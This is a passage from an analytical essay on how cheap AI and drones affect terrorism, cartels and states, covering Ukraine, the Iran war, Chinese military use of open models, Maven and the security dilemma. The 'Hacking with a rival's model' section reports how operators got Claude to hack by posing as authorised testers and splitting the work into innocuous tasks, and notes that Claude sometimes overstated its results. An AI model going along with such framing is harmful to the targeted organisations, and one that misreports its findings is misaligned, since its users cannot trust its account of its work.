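Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. The most common were stabbings (15), bombings (11) and arson attacks (7). Drones are not among the methods listed, although the method is missing for four attacks. Europol found that extremists used AI for propaganda and for preliminary research into attacks.

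Terrorist groups tend to be cautious about technology. CSIS notes that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks over the past decade. An untested device that fails can expose a whole network to the police, so a group with a reliable method has little reason to experiment. CSIS expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent but not to produce many more sophisticated attacks.

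### What the weaker side was missing

In the drone and hacking cases, each group already had most of what it needed, and cheap technology supplied a missing part. Cartels had money, grenades and willing fighters, and drones let them strike from the air. Extortionists had stolen logins and a way of demanding money, and AI let them do more work. A lone would-be bomber usually lacks materials, practice and a way to avoid arrest, and a chatbot provides none of these.

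Unlike a bomb-making manual, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, as an experienced accomplice would, but without the risk that the accomplice is an informer. Kempkey and colleagues therefore think it a realistic possibility that AI planning will increase both the number of attempts and their success rate in the near term. They also point out that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. The laboratory trials with novices also suggest that the effect of chatbots is limited.

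Asking for advice online can also get a plotter caught. In September 2025 Belgian police detected two young men through their internet searches about explosives. A company that runs a chatbot may notice similar questions, unless the plotter uses an open-weight model. A plotter needs only one model good enough to answer the question, and in May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generating models, by CSIS's count, though most are probably of little use to a terrorist.

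Governments can buy the same tools. Intelligence agencies use AI to transcribe and translate phone calls and to search for suspicious purchases, at some risk of accusing innocent people. Haiti's government has used drones against gangs in its capital, allegedly causing 80 casualties in one day. These tools help governments most where the state is strong. Many Latin American police forces have few defences against drones, and cartels control parts of Mexico so firmly that the government can barely patrol them. A cheap technology available to both sides may therefore favour a cartel in Michoacán but the police in Brussels.

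Terrorism totals do not settle whether AI has increased or reduced terrorism, because wars and the strength of governments affect them so much that they could hide a sizeable effect of AI. Terrorism fell to its lowest level in a decade in 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge*, even though terrorist groups were using more drones. In the same year, attacks by the Islamic State's West African branch rose from 20 to 92. Vision of Humanity's article on AI, *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, includes that increase, but more fighters, more money or a weaker army could equally explain it.

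### What incident reports leave out

Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse. Suppose 1,000 criminals try to use a model, 950 give up, 40 achieve something minor and 10 carry out a serious attack. A report on only those 10 would be accurate, but readers could not work out the success rate from it. Failed plots seldom attract attention unless the police make an arrest. The most careful attackers may also escape notice, so the published cases may omit successes as well as failures.

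Each AI company sees only its own users, and only part of what they do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with ordinary tools and sometimes use several companies' models in one operation. If criminals moved to open-weight models, the companies would record less misuse even if total misuse were rising. Anthropic cannot track an influence campaign's material once it leaves Claude, so it relies on outside researchers to learn whether anyone read it.

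Deciding what counts as misuse also takes judgement, because a request to translate a message or change some code might come from a fraudster or an office worker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls this difficulty a "gray zone". The companies have their own interests in what they report, because a dramatic case advertises the power of their models and their vigilance in catching the culprit, and they may never publish an embarrassing one. Still, the reports contain details that outsiders could not otherwise obtain, such as the Yemeni cell's return to Claude after its failed test.

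No case includes a comparison group. When Anthropic says that a campaign would previously have required many skilled operators, it is estimating what would have happened without AI. Such an estimate is plausible for the thefts that took hours and reached hundreds of organisations, because one person could hardly have typed the commands that fast. It is much less certain for the bomb plots, because the attackers also had videos, manuals and search engines. The role of drones is easier to judge because a quadcopter carries the grenade to its target, though a cartel without one might have sent gunmen.

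The number of plots that involve AI will become less informative over time. As chatbots become ordinary tools, more attackers will have consulted one, just as most attackers today have used a phone. This number would rise even if chatbots made no difference to any of the plots. To measure a chatbot's effect, investigators would need to compare the chat logs with what the attacker built and check whether the useful answers were already easy to find with a web search.

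## Cases of states

Most states can open factories, train thousands of operators and ask allies for satellite images, which a cartel cannot do. A cheap dual-use product might therefore do more for a weak state than for an armed group. The wars in Ukraine and Iran and the Chinese military's purchases provide evidence, though nobody can observe how the same wars would have gone without AI.

### Ukraine's drones

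Ukraine produced 3 million drones in 2025 and planned to produce over 7 million in 2026, according to Feldstein's *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War* (2026). Many small attack drones are "first-person-view" models, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. They often miss because jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot, or because hills and buildings block it as the drone descends.

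Add-on AI guidance lets the pilot lock on to a target, so that image-recognition software can steer the drone if the link fails. Ukraine mainly uses AI in drones for locking on and getting past Russian jamming, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego 2026), a paper for the London research institute Chatham House. Bego warns against overstating how autonomous the drones are, since people still fly them.

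The value of such guidance depends on how much it costs and how much it improves the hit rate. Suppose a drone costs $500 and one in five hits its target, so that each hit costs $2,500. If guidance adds $100 to the price and doubles the hit rate to 40 percent, a hit costs $1,500. But if jamming is light and the hit rate rises only to 22 percent, a hit costs about $2,700, and the army would do better to buy more plain drones. At these prices, guidance lowers the cost per hit only if it raises the hit rate above 24 percent. Real hit rates also depend on the pilot, the target and that week's jamming, so a figure from one unit may not apply to another.

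Technologies other than AI can also help keep a drone on course. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS, 2026) describes how relay drones repeat the pilot's signal from above, which keeps the link stable at low altitude and improves accuracy. Satellite internet has also given smaller drones long-range connections that only large military drones used to have. A rise in accuracy during the war could therefore come from AI, relay drones, satellite internet or pilots with more practice.

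Ukraine was short of weapons in 2022, and its urgent need for them also mattered. The government let start-ups test products quickly and bought them with little delay, and soldiers could report within days whether they worked. Bego cites reports that Ukrainian drones and AI systems routinely outperform those from Western companies. In March 2026, Ukrainian specialists went to help Gulf states and the US military defend themselves against Iranian drones.

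Ukraine became competitive in drone warfare within about four years, with the help of Western money, weapons and intelligence. Russia learned from the same battles. Although each drone is cheap, producing them in large numbers is expensive. At an illustrative price of $500 each, the millions of drones Ukraine produced in 2025 would have cost $1.5 billion, excluding pilots and radios.

### Iran's drones and missiles

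Iran took much longer. After the 1979 revolution, it could no longer get spare parts for its American aircraft and tanks, and Iraq invaded the next year. Iran showed its first drone, the Mohajer-1, in 1985. When the United States and Israel attacked on February 28, 2026, Iran had spent four decades developing drones and missiles it could make itself.

Feldstein gives these approximate prices for the main weapons on each side.

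| Weapon | Cost of one |
|---|---|
| Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that explodes on its target | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| Iranian ballistic missile | $1 million to $2 million |
| Interceptor for the US Patriot system (PAC-3) | $3.7 million |
| Interceptor for THAAD, a US system against ballistic missiles | $12.7 million |

Defenders usually fire two Patriot interceptors at each incoming weapon. Against a Shahed, they spend $7.4 million to stop a drone that costs at most $50,000, a ratio of at least 148 to one. Arthur Erickson, who runs the drone manufacturer Hylio, estimates a lower ratio per interception, from 10 to one up to 60 or 70 to one.

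Firing two interceptors at a much cheaper weapon can still be worth the money, because they cost far less than the radar or refinery they protect. The more serious problem is running out of interceptors. Countries in the region fired over 800 Patriot missiles in the first days of the war, worth about $3 billion at the PAC-3 price.

By the ceasefire, Iran had fired over 1,300 missiles and launched more than 4,400 drone attacks. If each attack used one drone, the missiles and drones together cost between $1.4 billion and $2.8 billion, less than those first Patriots cost. Ballistic missiles account for at least 85 percent of Iran's cost, so the cheap drones added little to it.

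Defenders shot down many of the drones, but Iran did not need most of them to get through. If 10 to 20 percent survived, each drone that got through cost Iran between $100,000 and $500,000. Iranian strikes damaged or destroyed at least 228 military structures or pieces of equipment, including a $300 million radar in Jordan and a $540 million command aircraft parked in Saudi Arabia. Attacks on energy sites stopped 17 percent of Qatar's liquefied natural gas exports, worth about $20 billion a year. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz with mines, small boats, drones and anti-ship missiles.

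This is competitive capability on a much larger scale than any cartel's, but the cheap weapons that let Iran hurt a stronger opponent did not protect it. Iran lost most of its senior leaders, much of its navy and at least 1,700 people, and the war did $270 billion of damage, equal to 57 percent of the country's annual economic output.

### How much AI and foreign help Iran had

Nobody has confirmed that AI guided Iran's attacks. In an April 2026 analysis, the IISS ranks the United States and Israel as the most advanced users of military AI in the Middle East. It says Iran has claimed to have AI-guided missiles, but that the claim has not been independently verified. *Tecnologías militares basadas en IA en Oriente Medio*, a page from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), reproduces the summary of the analysis. Turkey is developing its own AI weapons, and the United Arab Emirates has invested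 in Israeli and American arms companies.

Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* likewise calls the effect of AI on Iran's military operations unclear. The company, which sells intelligence on cyber threats, is much more confident that AI improved Iran's hacking and sped up its propaganda. It also thinks Russian support makes it more likely that AI-enabled tactics from the war in Ukraine helped Iranian drones. That is reasonable, but it would mean Iran gained the tactics through an ally, not because AI became cheaper.

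Help with targeting probably mattered more. Iranian drones became more accurate during the war, and Feldstein thinks Russian assistance is the likely reason. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports growing evidence that China supplied intelligence, satellite navigation, radar and electronic warfare technology. A drone flying to a fixed location needs accurate coordinates and a navigation signal, but it doesn't need AI.

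This help is part of a wider exchange. According to Kempkey and colleagues, who draw on work by CSIS, the war in Ukraine led China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to share battlefield lessons, cooperate on making drones and build common supply chains for parts. They did not have such a network before the war. The network can save a late-starting state years of trial and error, but only if that state is on good terms with its members. Elsewhere in the Middle East, smaller states without a defence industry still rely heavily on foreign suppliers for drones, according to IISS.

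### What China's armed forces buy

China is a great power with world-class AI companies, so it is a late starter only compared with the US military. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian companies and universities to supply the armed forces. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested how far this has gone. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024, and studied the 338 organisations that won at least two.

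Close to three-quarters of these organisations were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. As a group, the nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But they have not replaced the older suppliers, since 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers were still state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

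The 2,090 contracts with a stated value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That is tiny compared with China's military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The real total is certainly larger, because the data leave out classified contracts. Some vendors also probably have hidden or informal ties to the state.

*China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests from China's military over the same two years. One was for a system to control over 80 aircraft at once from more than 200 miles away, and many concerned ways to find American ships and submarines. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The military seems to be trying many things cheaply to see what works. The requests do not show which products were delivered or whether soldiers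 use them.

Probasco and colleagues also report that the Chinese military hopes decision-support software will make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers. If the software works, China might avoid some of the slow training that other armed forces need. But an officer who lacks judgement may be worse at noticing when the software is wrong, as novices were in the laboratory trials.

### Civilian models in military hands

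An army can also adapt a civilian model without its developer's permission. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT from Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that the American company Meta had released for public use. Two of the three institutions involved belonged to the Chinese military's leading research body. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back.

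Chinese researchers built ChatBIT on Llama to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Their starting point cost little because they did not have to pay for pre-training. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Llama appealed to Chinese researchers because it was flexible and efficient. Fortune (2024) notes that the version of Llama was a year old and that there are plenty of reasons for scepticism. An academic paper about a tool is also weak evidence that anyone uses it in the field.

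China soon had strong open models of its own. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) credits this open approach with keeping Chinese developers close to the frontier despite their limited compute. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. By March 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a military unit in Anhui province wanted "DeepSeek and other large models" for a cyber range, a network on which staff practise attacks. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to translate documents, compare images and analyse flight paths, and a third wanted it to help control groups of uncrewed vehicles.

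Other reviews of Chinese documents broadly agree.

- Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the military had adopted DeepSeek's models early that year, and likely that it used them for intelligence work. The second judgement rests on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a tool.
- In October 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of military procurement documents from the previous six months that asked for DeepSeek.
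- Reuters found a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, according to the Taipei Times (2025).
- A report by two US House committees, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes, adds that the military sought servers in January 2026 that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The committees did not identify a live operation that had used DeepSeek.

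The Chinese military seems able to take an interest in civilian AI very quickly, since it was requesting one model within three months of its release. American technology contributed to this, because DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips. The military also wants these chips for itself. In May 2025, one of its laboratories requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on radar and infrared signatures. The United States does not allow companies to export H100s to China. McFaul and Bresnick have seen hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware, but cannot tell how much of it the military obtained or uses.

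Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had also used distillation, training domestic systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that commercial models can spread military capability through the personal data they are trained on. An attacker can sometimes recover parts of that data by asking a model the right questions, and information about where people go and whom they know is useful for surveillance and targeting. They think governments may have to keep military AI and personal data entirely separate from commercial models. They also object that compute thresholds and limits on releasing weights do not address this risk.

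Their warning about personal data is plausible, but they acknowledge that their main examples of AI targeting, Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, are not foundation models. A state that wants to track people can also buy location data from a broker, which is probably easier than extracting it from a chatbot. The Chinese documents are evidence of more ordinary uses, such as translation and image analysis. For these, the army needs the model's general skill and supplies the data itself.

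### Hacking with a rival's model

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them before Anthropic closed the accounts it was using.

The operators told Claude the work was authorised security testing and divided it into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made only a handful of important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so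 the operators had to check its results.

China already had skilled hackers and good models, so Claude probably helped the group mainly by saving labour. A team that needs people for only a fifth of the work could in principle attack five times as many targets. Renting Claude also gave the group a frontier model without the lag of open-weight models, but it let an American company watch the operation and end it. A military that expects to fight the United States could hardly rely on that arrangement, which may be one reason Chinese units request models they can run on their own servers.

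### Maven and the cost of scale

Unlike Iran, the United States had more information than its staff could read and more weapons than they could assign. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into this work. Officers had been recording targets in Excel, making slides in PowerPoint and sending written analysis to commanders in Word.

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs, puts drone footage, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one screen. In the Iran war it used Anthropic's Claude. The system ranked possible targets, produced coordinates, suggested a weapon for each and drafted a legal justification. A commander then approved or rejected the strike. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and destroyed over 13,000 by the ceasefire.

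In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about 2,000 people prepared 20,000 strikes. By 2020, twenty soldiers using Maven could handle the same volume. In 2024 the Pentagon set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. That is one every 3.6 seconds, as Vision of Humanity points out, or one every 72 seconds for each person if twenty share the work. *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026) presents this as the latest stage in a long military effort to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it.

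A weaker state could rent a similar language model for little money, but it could not easily obtain the satellites, drones and intercepted calls that Maven depends on for information, the secure networks that carry it, or the costly weapons needed to act on it. US forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, and analysts put the cost of the campaign at $1 billion to $2 billion a day. Bego cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion, for all purposes, with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. An ally can buy some of this ready-made. NATO has acquired a version of Maven, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

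Thousands of accurate strikes did not disarm Iran. Intelligence reports suggest it regained the use of most of its missile sites and launchers, including 30 of the 33 sites along the Strait of Hormuz. American planners had largely run out of high-value targets by the ceasefire, so finding more targets faster would have helped little.

### The school in Minab

A US strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives a toll of about 120 children, and Feldstein gives more than 150.

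The cause of the strike is still in dispute. *How AI is shaping the war in Iran* (Howard, 2026) attributes it to outdated data. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials also blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and says the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, says it remains unclear how closely people supervised the AI tools used in Iran, and insists that people must be accountable for the results.

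These explanations can all be partly true. An old record might still list a building as military after it has become a school. Software can pass that record along, and an officer with about a minute to decide may not look for a newer photograph. Until the Pentagon publishes what happened, nobody outside it can say whether a slower process would have caught the mistake.

Speed raises the number of mistakes even if accuracy stays the same. If 1 percent of targets are wrong, a force that goes from 100 strikes a day to 1,000 goes from one mistake a day to ten. Israel's Lavender system, which identified suspected militants in Gaza, made errors in roughly 10 percent of cases and flagged as many as 37,000 people. That implies it wrongly flagged about 3,700 people, though not all of them were necessarily attacked. Officers sometimes had as little as twenty seconds to approve a target.

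### Whether middle powers can catch up

Bego argues that the current boom in defence spending could help smaller countries build their own AI industries. When a government becomes a start-up's first customer, the work attracts engineers and investors, and some of what they learn reaches civilian products. If investors then lose faith in expensive frontier models, cheaper open ones will attract more attention, and countries that are good at applying AI will become more competitive.

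Israel and South Korea are her best examples. Israel ranks 97th in the world by population and 29th by economic output, but seventh in AI by one measure. South Korea has brought its large companies into military production and become an important arms exporter. But both countries have lived under threat for decades and had strong technology sectors before the boom, so they support the claim that a middle power can specialise more than the claim that it can do so quickly.

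There is some reason for optimism about Europe, as venture capital for dual-use AI in the European Union grew by around 80 percent between 2024 and 2025. But US investment in defence technology is still about three times that of the European members of NATO combined. If Europe invested $1 billion and the United States $3 billion, and these amounts grew by 80 and 40 percent a year, Europe would invest $1.8 billion and the United States $4.2 billion after one year. The gap would have widened from $2 billion to $2.4 billion even though Europe's investment grew twice as fast, and Europe would need more than four years at those rates to catch up.

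Bego calls her conclusions speculative and does not assess how well AI works in battle. Investment is therefore a sign of what governments and investors expect. Of her examples, only Ukraine has so far tested its recent products at length against a major power.

### What AI contributed and which theories fit

The cases differ in how much of the result AI can explain.

| Case | What the state gained | AI's part | What else it needed |
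|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Precise strikes in large numbers, and skills it can export | Helps drones reach their targets despite jamming | Cheap drones, relays, satellite links, Western aid and the pressure of war |
| Iran | Costly damage to bases and energy sites across the region | None confirmed in its strikes | Forty years of making drones and missiles, and probably Russian and Chinese help |
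| China | Many small military experiments with civilian models | Central, but with no confirmed use in combat | Strong AI companies and American-designed chips |
| Chinese state-backed hackers | Access to a few organisations with little labour | Most of the work | Experienced operators and an American company's model |

Iran fits Gilli and Gilli's theory about complexity. It could not maintain a modern air force, so it built simple weapons that still worked when most of them failed to reach their targets. Part of a growing attack still got through when defenders fired more Patriot interceptors, much as Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile example would predict. Ukraine's cheap counter-drone weapons could change that if they bring the price of an interception close to that of a Shahed drone.

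Horowitz's theory about organisational change explains more of the Ukrainian and American cases. Maven spread because it sped up a job that staff officers already did, and the Chinese military is asking for help with similar tasks. Ukraine made a harder change, building much of its war effort around small drones while fighting for survival. A country at peace could buy the same drones and software and still lack the pilots, repair workshops and habit of rapid testing that made them effective.

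China's use of civilian models matches the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. ChatBIT started from a free, year-old model, while the US military could use one of the best available. The hackers avoided that delay by renting access to Claude.

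## Theories of why hidden use breeds distrust

Office workers and armed forces both use models such as Claude and DeepSeek, so a foreign government learns little about a state's plans from knowing that the state has one. This uncertainty does not have to lead to distrust, since people rarely know everything their neighbours own and seldom arm themselves over it. The theory of the security dilemma explains why states may find uncertainty harder to tolerate than individuals do.

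### When one state's safety threatens another

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins with a group of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Everyone would rather share the stag than eat a rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that someone else will run after a rabbit may leave first, and the hunt then fails.

States also face the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever Britain intended.

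The danger depends partly on what a state would lose by trusting the wrong neighbour. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear, because the sea protected it. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it had to react to smaller signs of trouble.

Jervis's two features of military technology, the balance between attack and defence and how easily outsiders can tell them apart, give four cases.

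| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous case: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first | The dilemma remains, but states can often all be secure at once |
| **They look different** | Aggression is possible, but other states get some warning | The safest case |

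Jervis thought that in most periods of history offensive and defensive forces looked alike but defence had the advantage. Europe before 1914 resembled the most dangerous case, in which the forces look alike and attack has the advantage, largely because its leaders believed that attack was much easier than defence. He thought they had misunderstood their own weapons and could have been far safer. Governments' beliefs about AI may similarly matter as much as what it can do.

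Nuclear missiles show how a visible difference between weapons can reduce distrust. A country could use land-based missiles to destroy an enemy's cities in retaliation or its missiles in a first strike, so each side had reason to fear the other's new land-based missiles. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were not suited to hunting other submarines, so a country could build more of them without weakening its rival's ability to retaliate.

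Few weapons are easy to classify as offensive or defensive. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem defensive because they can be used only once enemy planes come within range.

### Asking first whether a technology is military

An observer who compares offensive and defensive weapons already knows that they are weapons. Hickey draws on 2019 work by the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who first asks whether a capability is military at all. It makes little sense to call a data centre offensive or defensive before knowing whether an army uses it.

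Vaynman and Volpe call the ease of answering this question "distinguishability" and break it into four parts:

- **Physical characteristics.** A language model's file looks much the same whoever uses it.
- **Development.** The civilian and military versions of a technology may need different factories and methods. Two AI models can share everything up to the last round of fine-tuning.
- **Deployment.** In the 1970s American and Soviet space rockets stood above ground at launch centres, while military missiles sat in underground silos at isolated sites. Civilian and military models can run in similar data centres.
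- **Speed of conversion.** The longer it takes to turn a civilian product into a military one, the more time others have to notice. Fine-tuning is fast.

AI scores poorly on all four, at least until someone connects it to a weapon. Inspectors could settle some doubts, but AI is so widely used that they might also learn other military and commercial secrets.

Governments faced a similar problem with railways. In 1903 a British army memo considered whether to build a line towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If both countries built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no safer. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so the memo favoured building. Jervis points out that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

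Jervis also observes that a new transport link alarms other states more when it has no commercial value, because only a military purpose can explain it. This complicates the argument about AI, because a plausible civilian purpose makes any one purchase less alarming, though it also gives an aggressor an excuse and makes a peaceful state's explanation less convincing.

### What an outsider can see at each stage

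Hickey divides the making and use of a foundation model into four stages. The table gives his ratings of distinguishability and the main evidence available to an outsider.

| Stage | What an outsider might see | What stays hidden | How distinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chip-making machines, chip shipments, power use and heat | What the model is for | Very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for compute |
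| Model capabilities | Published test results | Skills added later in secret | Lower as models become more general |
| System uses | Weapons and their trials | Which software the weapons run | Medium for software, high for hardware |
| Deployment | Contracts, rules and military partnerships | How much each civilian advance helps the army | Higher if armies use specialised models, lower if they use civilian ones |

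Chips are the easiest input to AI to trace. When Hickey wrote in 2024, only the Dutch company ASML made the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it had few customers, so governments could track the machines. Satellites and other sensors may also detect the power use and heat of a large training run. An observer can therefore learn that a state is probably training a large model, but not why the state is training it.

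Observers can infer little about a buyer's purpose from the chips, because games companies and banks want them too. Weapons often need durable, reliable chips more than fast ones, which gives observers some guidance, but military researchers and intelligence analysts can use the same chips as a company. The data used for fine-tuning would reveal much more, but a small set of labelled pictures is easy to hide.

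**Model capabilities.** An AI model's capabilities are harder for outsiders to estimate than a missile's range, because even the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do, and fine-tuning may change the answer. Many of its skills also have both military and civilian uses. Long-term planning, for example, helps both generals and shipping companies.

A general model therefore makes it harder for a state to show peaceful intentions by limiting what a system can do. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American system that defends against short- and medium-range missiles. He writes that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported deploying it in the Black Sea because it would be of little use against Russian missiles. That limitation allowed the United States to show that it was worried about Iran. Software that could also track longer-range missiles would have been less reassuring, although Aegis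 would still have needed different hardware to stop them.

Weapons provide the best evidence of how a state uses its systems. Hacking provides much less, because a state may break into a rival's network to learn about threats and later use the same access to attack. The victim also may not know who broke in.

AI may also change how well governments can observe one another. It makes false documents and images easier to produce, but it also helps analysts search satellite pictures, radio signals and purchase records together. A state that wants to deceive these analysts has to make all three sources consistent with one another. Hickey leaves open which effect will be larger.

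Hickey suggests comparing how much an advance improves military and civilian work. If it makes a model 8 percent better at military tasks and 10 percent better at civilian ones, the ratio is 0.8. When the ratio is near one, outsiders can hardly tell economic progress from military progress.

In 2024 Hickey thought the ratio was low, because armed forces made little use of foundation models. Maven's use of Claude and the Chinese military's requests for DeepSeek suggest the ratio has since risen for analysis and planning. It may still be low for small drones, which need light, fast models that run on board. Hickey expects the least separation in scientific and engineering research, where armies and companies want very similar help.

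### How low cost adds to the uncertainty

Cheap conversion makes AI harder to interpret in three ways. Most simply, it leaves less to see, as the vehicle detector showed.

Dual-use technology also shortens the warning a country gets before a rival arms. Jervis argues that a peaceful state can keep fewer weapons if an aggressor needs a long time to acquire offensive ones and cannot hide them. Suppose a country needs a year to prepare a defence. If its rival would take three years to convert a civilian industry to military use, the country can wait. If the rival needs only a few weeks, the country has to prepare in advance, even if the industry really is civilian now.

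Finally, promises of restraint are less credible when a state can convert civilian technology to military use quickly and cheaply. A state can reassure others by giving up something that an aggressor would want to keep. Scrapping a battleship shows restraint because replacing it takes years, but deleting the military version of an AI model offers little reassurance if the state could make another one next month.

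All three effects are strongest in uses that rely mainly on software, such as hacking, translation and intelligence analysis. A drone force still needs drones, pilots and bases, which a rival can watch for, so the low cost of AI does not make every military use equally hard to detect.

### A numerical example

Suppose a state, the observer, has a rival with a 20 percent chance of being hostile. Arming costs the observer 1 unit, and if it is unarmed against a hostile rival, it loses 10. If arming prevents that loss, the observer should arm whenever the chance of hostility exceeds 10 percent.

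Now suppose the rival can build an opaque technology with both civilian and military uses. Hostile states build it 90 percent of the time, and peaceful ones build it 80 percent of the time because their companies want it. In 100 cases, 20 rivals are hostile and 80 are peaceful. Of the 82 rivals that build it, 18 are hostile, or 22 percent. Of the 18 that do not, 2 are hostile, or 11 percent. Both figures are above 10 percent, so the observer arms whether or not the rival builds the technology.

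The result changes if the military version is recognisable. Of the hostile states, 90 percent still build it, but only 10 percent of peaceful states do, perhaps for their own defence.

| | Opaque technology | Recognisable military version |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals that build it, out of 100 | 82 | 26 |
| Chance of hostility if the rival builds | 22 percent | 69 percent |
| Chance of hostility if it does not | 11 percent | 3 percent |
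| Cases in which the observer arms | 100 | 26 |
| Peaceful rivals it arms against | 80 | 8 |
| Hostile rivals it fails to arm against | 0 | 2 |

The observer's estimates, weighted by how often it makes them, average 20 percent in both columns, which is where it started. A rival that builds the opaque technology looks less threatening than one that builds a recognisable weapon. But peaceful rivals cannot bring the estimate below 10 percent when the technology is opaque, so opacity causes needless arming by preventing reassurance.

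The observer would also prefer the recognisable version. It would spend 26 units on arms across the 100 cases and lose 20 to the two hostile rivals it missed, a total of 46. With the opaque technology, it would spend 100.

But opacity can also reduce arming. If an unarmed observer lost only 4 units when facing a hostile rival, it would arm when the probability of hostility exceeded 25 percent. It would then never arm in response to the opaque technology, but would still arm in 26 cases in response to the recognisable one. Opacity keeps observers close to what they already believed, so it leaves nervous states nervous and may cause a relaxed state to miss a real threat.

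The example also covers only one decision, while an arms race requires the rival to respond. A rival that understood the observer's position would know that the observer arms against everyone, and would not see its arming as hostile. Jervis thinks states seldom reason this way because they underestimate how threatening they look to others. The observer's new weapons may also raise the rival's potential loss. If that loss rises from 10 units to 20 while the loss from arming stays at 1, the rival should arm once the chance of hostility exceeds 5 percent, instead of 10 percent.

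### Intentions that change or stay unclear

Even if a state knew exactly how another uses AI today, it could not know what a later government would do. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state has to consider that a peaceful neighbour may become hostile.

Suppose the observer in the example sees that its rival has not built the recognisable weapon, and lowers its estimate to 3 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that a peaceful rival will turn hostile before the observer could respond, the combined risk is about 12 percent, and the observer arms after all. If that chance is 5 percent, the combined risk is below 8 percent, and the observer does not arm. Slow conversion would help because the observer could respond after the change.

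Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, goes further and argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions. If so, rivals would distrust each other even if each could see exactly how the other used AI. Other scholars, including Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, have challenged this view. In the numerical example, however, the observer does not need to be confident. Evidence can leave real doubt about a rival's intentions and still reduce the risk enough to make arming a waste of money.

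### Whether leaders look at weapons at all

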